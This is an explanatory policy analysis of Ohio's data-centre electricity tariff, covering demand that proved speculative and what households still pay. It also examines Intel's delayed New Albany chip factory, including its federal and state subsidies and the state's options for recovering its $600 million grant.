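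PUCO replied that data centres pose a different kind of risk. EPRI's *Regulatory, Policy, and Technology Trends Digest* (2025) quotes the order as finding "industry-wide risks that are not present with other types of customers". AEP Ohio's testimony partly supports this. Its largest industrial customers had peaked at a few hundred megawatts, while several companies were considering data centres of 1,000 MW or more, so a single cancellation could leave far more capacity unused. AEP Ohio also testified that data centres support less than one direct job per megawatt, against about 25 for other business customers. That may be a reason to keep capacity free for other businesses, but it has no bearing on whether a data centre will use the power it reserves.

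The Ohio Consumers' Counsel backed the tariff because it wanted data centres to bear the risk of lines going unused. It argues in *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) that the technology companies' alternative would have shifted more costs onto household bills.

The manufacturers' expert witness testified that the tariff itself could "create several billion dollars in new costs to customers", according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025). This could happen if signed contracts led to new transmission lines that outlasted the contracts, since a line can serve for decades and a data centre could be gone after 12 years. But the manufacturers' rival settlement would have had the same problem with a lower minimum, so this is a better argument for longer contracts or fewer new lines than for that settlement.

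The Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) objects instead that the tariff could drive data centres to other states. Companies still signed for 5,642 MW on the new terms, but it is unknown how many would have signed on easier terms.

PUCO upheld its decision in early September 2025, rejecting a challenge by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the manufacturers, News From The States reported. The manufacturers' group appealed to the Ohio Supreme Court, where the case was pending in March 2026, according to The Center Square's *Power company's data center tariffs before Ohio Supreme Court* (2026). The court appears not to have ruled since, and the tariff was still in AEP Ohio's September tariff book.

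### How much of the demand was real

After the tariff took effect, requests for power fell to less than half of the original total of about 30,000 MW. To stay in the queue, companies had to show that they controlled a specific site and pay $10,000 to $100,000 for a study of its power needs. By the deadline of 8 September 2025, they had requested studies for 36 sites with a combined 13,022.7 MW, according to a letter to customers from AEP Ohio (2025).

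More than half of the apparent demand had therefore disappeared before anyone had to sign a contract with an 85 percent minimum. A $100,000 fee is tiny next to the cost of a large data centre, so it probably put off few serious projects. Most of the missing demand was more likely speculative, or came from developers who had asked about several sites for one project.

The next drop is harder to interpret. When AEP Ohio sent out contracts, companies signed for only 5,642 MW, or 43 percent of what it had studied. AEP Ohio credits the tariff with filtering out uncertain projects. But it told customers in its letter that none of the new sites could get reliable service before about the end of 2031, and that sites totalling 4,353 MW would have to wait until about 2033. Even the 2031 date depended on PJM choosing AEP's proposal for a new high-voltage line from Indiana. A developer with land, money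 and tenants might well have gone elsewhere rather than wait six years, whatever the minimum charge.

The manufacturers dispute that demand fell. Their president, Ryan Augsburger, said the 30,000 MW was a claim AEP made to the media, never a planning forecast, and that AEP had not lowered the forecasts it gives PJM. AEP's paper for PJM partly supports his account. It starts from about 35,000 MW of requests in Ohio, keeps only customers who control their land and are prepared to sign contracts, and then scales their demand down to the 60 percent minimum. AEP therefore gave PJM less than the full figure, but still included projects that had not signed contracts.

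PJM uses demand forecasts when it secures generating capacity for future years. If the forecasts are too high, customers pay now for power plants that data centres may never need. The tariff should make AEP Ohio's part of the forecast more reliable, as long as AEP bases it on signed contracts.

Even after the reduction, AEP Ohio expects almost 18,000 MW of contracted data centres to come online by 2035. That exceeds its customers' combined peak demand in recent years, which has been 8,000 to 10,500 MW.

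### What households still pay

None of this is evidence that household bills have fallen. The tariff is meant to prevent the future cost of unused lines, and the new sites will not open for years. AEP Ohio's residential customers pay 4.34 cents per kWh for transmission, or about $43 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kWh.

The tariff also does little about the price of electricity itself. AEP Ohio owns no power plants, and its study of the new sites did not consider whether there would be enough generation for them or how they would affect wholesale prices. According to EPRI, the Virginia utility Dominion proposed a tariff for large customers with a 60 percent minimum for generation and an 85 percent minimum for the lines. Ohio's tariff has no minimum for generation, so data centres could push up wholesale prices for everyone even while paying in full for their lines.

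PUCO dealt with a narrower part of this problem on 5 August 2026. Ohio customers can choose their electricity supplier, and AEP Ohio must supply those who do not. If a large data centre suddenly switched to this default supply, the cost of buying the data centre's power could fall on households with the same supply. Under PUCO's interim rules, a data centre must give 180 days' notice, and AEP Ohio must buy its power separately and charge it the full cost. PUCO says the rules are meant to keep those costs away from other default customers.

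An order of 1 April 2026 in AEP Ohio's general rate case led to a smaller change, an extra charge of $20,000 a month for new data centres that connect at transmission voltage. For the 100 MW site, this adds less than 4 percent to the minimum transmission charge. AEP Ohio had warned that the exemption for older contracts might change in the same case, but the 60 percent minimum stayed in place.

Five data-centre companies have also agreed to provide $8.4 million for household bill relief, which would reach about 21,000 people at roughly $400 each, according to Shillcock (2026), in *Few Ohioans facing higher electric bills will benefit*. The relief will not affect most customers' bills.

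Ohioans also support data centres through the tax system. The state exempts qualifying data centres' equipment from sales tax, and local officials can offer tax abatements. In 2025 the General Assembly voted to end the sales-tax exemption through HB 96, the budget that also required school AI policies, but DeWine vetoed the repeal. The April edition of Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) says new state and federal rules on data centres were also under consideration, and it encourages consumers to take their concerns to their representatives.

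## Intel's New Albany factory: promises, public money and delays

Intel is building two semiconductor factories, known as fabs, among the data centres of New Albany. It announced the project in January 2022, with DeWine and Husted as its main backers in the state. Intel promised to invest $20 billion, create 3,000 permanent jobs and 7,000 construction jobs, and start production in 2025. It now puts the cost at more than $28 billion and expects to make its first chips there in 2030 or 2031.

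AI developers need large numbers of advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's supply but cannot keep up with demand, according to WYSU's *Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab*. Intel planned to make processors at New Albany with 14A, one of its most advanced manufacturing processes, and later generations, according to *Intel Corporation (Ohio)*, a page from NIST, the federal agency that handles the chip grants.

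That plan may have changed. In September 2026 HardverFokusz.hu's *Amerikai memóriagyártásról tárgyal az Intel és az SK Hynix* (2026) reported that Intel would start 14A production in Oregon instead. The Ohio factory could still make 14A chips later, but Intel would no longer need it to launch them.

### How the opening date slipped

| Announced | Plan | Intel's explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2022 | Production from 2025 | Original plan |
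| February 2024 | No production in 2025; the target moved to 2027 or 2028 | The 2025 date was "aggressive" |
| February 2025 | First fab finished in 2030 and producing in 2030 or 2031; second finished in 2031 and producing in 2032 | Production should match Intel's needs and market demand |
| July 2025 | Slower construction, with no new dates | Intel had invested too much, too soon |

Intel acknowledged the first delay in an email, according to WYSU's *Intel says finish for first phase of Ohio megaproject will be later* (2024). TweakTown's *Intel delays expensive $100 billion Ohio semiconductor fab into the next decade* gives the next dates as 2027 to 2028. Husted said in December 2024 that Intel had been "cash-starved" and so could not build as fast as it had intended, according to WYSU's *Federal CHIPS funds reinvigorate Intel project in Ohio* (2024). His explanation is plausible because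 only the month before, the US Commerce Department had finalised Intel's award under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that funds domestic chip manufacturing.

By 2025 the explanation for the delays had shifted from money to customer demand. In Intel's *Ohio One Construction Timeline Update* (2025), manufacturing chief Naga Chandrasekaran told staff that work would continue at a slower pace and could speed up "if customer demand warrants". Lip-Bu Tan, who became chief executive that March, slowed construction again in July. He also laid off 15 percent of Intel's workforce and dropped planned projects in Germany and Poland, as WYSU's *DeWine says Intel has affirmed its commitment to Ohio* (2025) reports. Intel kept the Ohio project, but Tan did not say how much longer the new slowdown would delay it.

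The current dates therefore depend on orders that Intel may not have. Tim Bubb, a commissioner in Licking County, where the site is, told WYSU in August 2026 that as far as he knew Intel had not ordered the chipmaking machines, which take about two years to arrive. If he is right, Intel would have to order them by about 2028 to start production in 2030, or by about 2029 to start in 2031. An equipment order would be much better evidence of an opening date than Intel saying again that it is committed to the project.

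Intel said that August that it was still on track for 2031, but would not say how much of the site it had built. In October 2026 crews installed the first major structural truss on the first fab, according to *Intel in Ohio*, a page from JobsOhio, the state's private economic development corporation. The second fab is further behind, and foundation work there was still under way in September, according to HardverFokusz.hu.

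Another company may use part of the site. In July 2026 the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix denied that it was trying to buy the campus, according to *SK Hynix denies report it is pursuing deal for Intel's Ohio fab* (Wang, 2026). Two months later Reuters reported that SK Hynix was in talks about leasing space there or forming a joint venture with Intel and large cloud companies. SK Hynix said it had decided nothing, and Intel declined to comment, according to TechSpot's *SK Hynix eyes Intel's Ohio fabs for US memory production* (2026). The July denial was about a purchase, so it does not rule out a lease. South Korea's government might have to review any deal that moved sensitive memory technology abroad.

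### Who has paid what

| Source | Amount | Paid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federal CHIPS Act award | Up to $7.865 billion in four states, including $1.5 billion for Ohio | $2.2 billion across all four states by March 2025; the rest became part of a share purchase |
| Ohio onshoring grant | $600 million | All of it, in October 2023 |
| Ohio water reclamation grant | $300 million | Nothing by March 2025 |
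| Ohio job creation tax credit | $475 million | Nothing by March 2025 |
| Ohio roads and other infrastructure | About $300 million | Goes to public works, not to Intel |
| New Albany infrastructure | $180 million | Goes to public works, not to Intel |

The state and city figures come from Axios' *Intel's new timeline conflicts with promised deadline* (2025). The state's four items add up to about $1.7 billion, less than the $2 billion WYSU gives for the whole package.

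The federal award covered Arizona, New Mexico and Oregon as well as Ohio. Intel could also claim a federal tax credit, which it put at 25 percent of investment when it announced the award (Intel, 2024). Unlike the Ohio grant, the credit grows only as Intel invests. If the full $20 billion in New Albany qualified, the credit would be worth $5 billion at that rate, more than three times the grant.

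In August 2025 the Trump administration turned the unpaid part of the award into an investment. The government agreed to buy just under 10 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion, at $20.47 a share. About $5.7 billion of this was the rest of the CHIPS Act award, and $3.2 billion came from a separate programme for secure defence chips. The deal removed the government's right to reclaim the $2.2 billion it had already paid. Intel said the amended funding agreement no longer included the project milestones.

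The Commerce Department can therefore no longer hold back grant money if construction in New Albany falls behind. The federal government can still press Intel as a large shareholder, but shareholders want profits, and building more slowly in Ohio may well be more profitable. Intel's share price rose sharply in the spring of 2026, so federal taxpayers have gained on paper, but Ohio's agreement gives the state no shares.

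### What Ohio can recover

The Ohio Department of Development's *Grant Agreement* (2022) sets the terms of the $600 million. Intel must finish both fab buildings, invest at least $20 billion, and have 3,000 new full-time employees with a combined annual payroll of $405 million by 31 December 2028. The agreement does not require the fabs to have produced any chips by then, or hold Intel to the later figure of $28 billion.

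On its own timetable, Intel will miss the deadline by about two years for the first building and three for the second, but it is not yet in breach. If it expects to be late, it must request an extension at least a year ahead, by the end of 2027. In March 2025 the department told Axios that Intel had not asked for a change, and there is no sign that it has since. The decision on any extension will probably fall to Acton's administration.

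The state has "sole discretion" over an extension but must use that discretion reasonably and consider market conditions affecting Intel. The department's director decides what counts as a market condition. Intel could cite weak demand for its manufacturing services, and the state could respond that demand for AI chips has risen sharply.

If the state refused and the deadline passed, recovering the money would take several steps:

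1. Senior officials from the state and Intel meet to discuss the default and possible remedies.
2. The state gives written notice, and Intel has 60 days to take "significant steps" to fix the failure.
3. If it does not, the state may demand repayment on a further 60 days' notice.
4. The state may then waive some or all of the repayment because of market conditions.

The second step could cause a dispute, because Intel might argue that construction at the site is evidence of significant steps and that it is therefore not in default. The repayment clause seems to favour the state, because it overrides conflicting terms and requires Intel to have cured the failure, which it could hardly do in 60 days with an unfinished fab. But the clause also excuses Intel if the state finds that it has "significantly satisfied" its obligations, a phrase the agreement does not define.

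Under the agreement, missing CHIPS Act funding is an example of a market condition that could justify a waiver. Intel has since received federal money for its shares, on easier terms than the original award, so it would now struggle to blame a shortfall on missing federal funding.

Except in cases of fraud, Intel would have to repay at most the grant itself, without interest. The state paid the money more than five years before the deadline. At 4 percent simple interest, having the money that early is worth roughly $125 million to Intel, which Ohio could not recover even if Intel abandoned the project. The penalty for filing an annual progress report late is $500 a month.

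State officials have differed on when Ohio might take back Intel's incentives. In February 2024 DeWine's spokesman, Dan Tierney, said the state would do so only if Intel pulled out completely. That December, Husted said the state could get its money back if Intel did not "build the fabs, create the jobs". Husted was describing what the agreement allows, and Tierney how the administration meant to use it. Tierney's statement probably weakened the state's bargaining position, since it implied that Intel could be late without losing money.

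Any deal with SK Hynix that transferred Intel's agreement with the state would need the state's written consent, which the state may not unreasonably withhold. It is less clear whether SK Hynix's employees would count towards the 3,000 jobs if it became a tenant, because the agreement describes a project that Intel develops itself. The state would benefit from settling this in a written amendment before any tenant moves in.

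### Measuring Intel's progress

Intel must report to the state by 1 March each year, so its progress can be compared with the 2028 commitments. It had spent about $1.5 billion by the end of 2023 (Ohio Governor's Office, *Statewide Impact of Ohio Intel Project Evident in Initial Progress Report*, 2024) and $3.7 billion by the end of 2024 (WYSU, *Intel says almost $7 billion committed so far to Licking County project*, 2025). Intel's latest letter to the state put the total at $5.26 billion by the end of 2025, including $1.53 billion spent that year (WHIO-TV, 2026).

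That is 26 percent of the required $20 billion, with three years left. To meet the commitment, Intel would have to spend about $4.9 billion a year, more than three times what it spent in 2025. At the 2025 pace, its total would reach just under $10 billion by the deadline.

Spending alone may make Intel look further behind than it is, since chipmaking machines are usually a fab's largest cost and come late in the project. Spending plus money committed in signed contracts rose from $4.5 billion at the end of 2023 to $6.9 billion a year later, and WYSU still put the total at close to $7 billion in August 2026. Intel therefore seems to have mostly worked through existing contracts in 2025 and signed few new ones, which fits Tan's order to slow down.

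Intel is further behind on jobs, with 162 employees on site at the end of 2025, or about 5 percent of the promised 3,000. If they earn the promised average of $135,000, their payroll is about $22 million, compared with the required $405 million. The count may leave out Ohioans whom Intel has hired and is training at its fabs in other states. Most factory jobs cannot start until the factory is built, so the headcount will probably stay low until close to 2030. Construction has provided more work, and workers from 83 of Ohio's 88 counties have logged more than 10 million hours.

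For the federal award, NIST lists 1,500 manufacturing jobs and 5,000 construction jobs in New Albany, based on one new fab, and notes that Intel's larger plans would add more. Intel's agreement with Ohio still requires 3,000 jobs. Now that the federal milestones are gone, the state agreement is the main public contract that ties money to a date in New Albany.

### Patience or repayment

Supporters argue that Ohio committed to decades of chipmaking, so whether the fabs open matters more than a delay of a few years. Kenny McDonald, who heads the regional development group One Columbus, said in July 2025 that the strategic need for US-made chips remains even if timelines shift. Bubb calls the project "too big to fail" and believes someone will make chips there even if Intel does not. By May 2026 Intel's recovery had encouraged state leaders, and DeWine's office said he remained optimistic, according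 to Axios' *As stock soars, good vibes are back for Intel in Ohio* (2026).

The best reason for Ohio to be patient is that Intel has put almost nine times the state's grant into the site and would lose much of that money by walking away. Demanding $600 million back would also take cash from a project that has mainly lacked cash and customers. Even so, Intel could leave the second fab at its foundations for years, or finish the buildings and wait for a tenant.

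Critics object that the public paid early while Intel kept control of the schedule. In *US contract with Intel rolls back promises made to Ohioans*, a release from the research group Policy Matters Ohio, Stein (2024) complained that the federal deal lacked public, enforceable benchmarks and that the contract was secret. The removal of the milestones nine months later strengthened this criticism. Bernie Moreno, a Republican US senator from Ohio, wrote to Tan in September 2025 that the site was "nowhere near where your company said it would be" (Senator Moreno's office, 2025).

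The critics were largely right about the onshoring grant. Ohio paid $300 million for each fab in 2023, including the one still at the foundation stage three years later. The water grant and the tax credit were better protected, since the state had paid neither by March 2025. The public keeps the roads and water lines whatever Intel does, but they may be larger than New Albany needs without the fabs. The city's mayor, Sloan Spalding, told WYSU that some suppliers that planned to work with Intel are also waiting to start.

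Intel needs an extension that Ohio can refuse, so the state could set conditions for granting it instead of waiting quietly or demanding all the money back. Reasonable conditions would include a public date for ordering equipment, separate deadlines for each fab, and repayment of the second fab's $300 million if work on it stops. Intel would have to agree to any new terms in writing, and the state will have the most leverage before it grants the extension.
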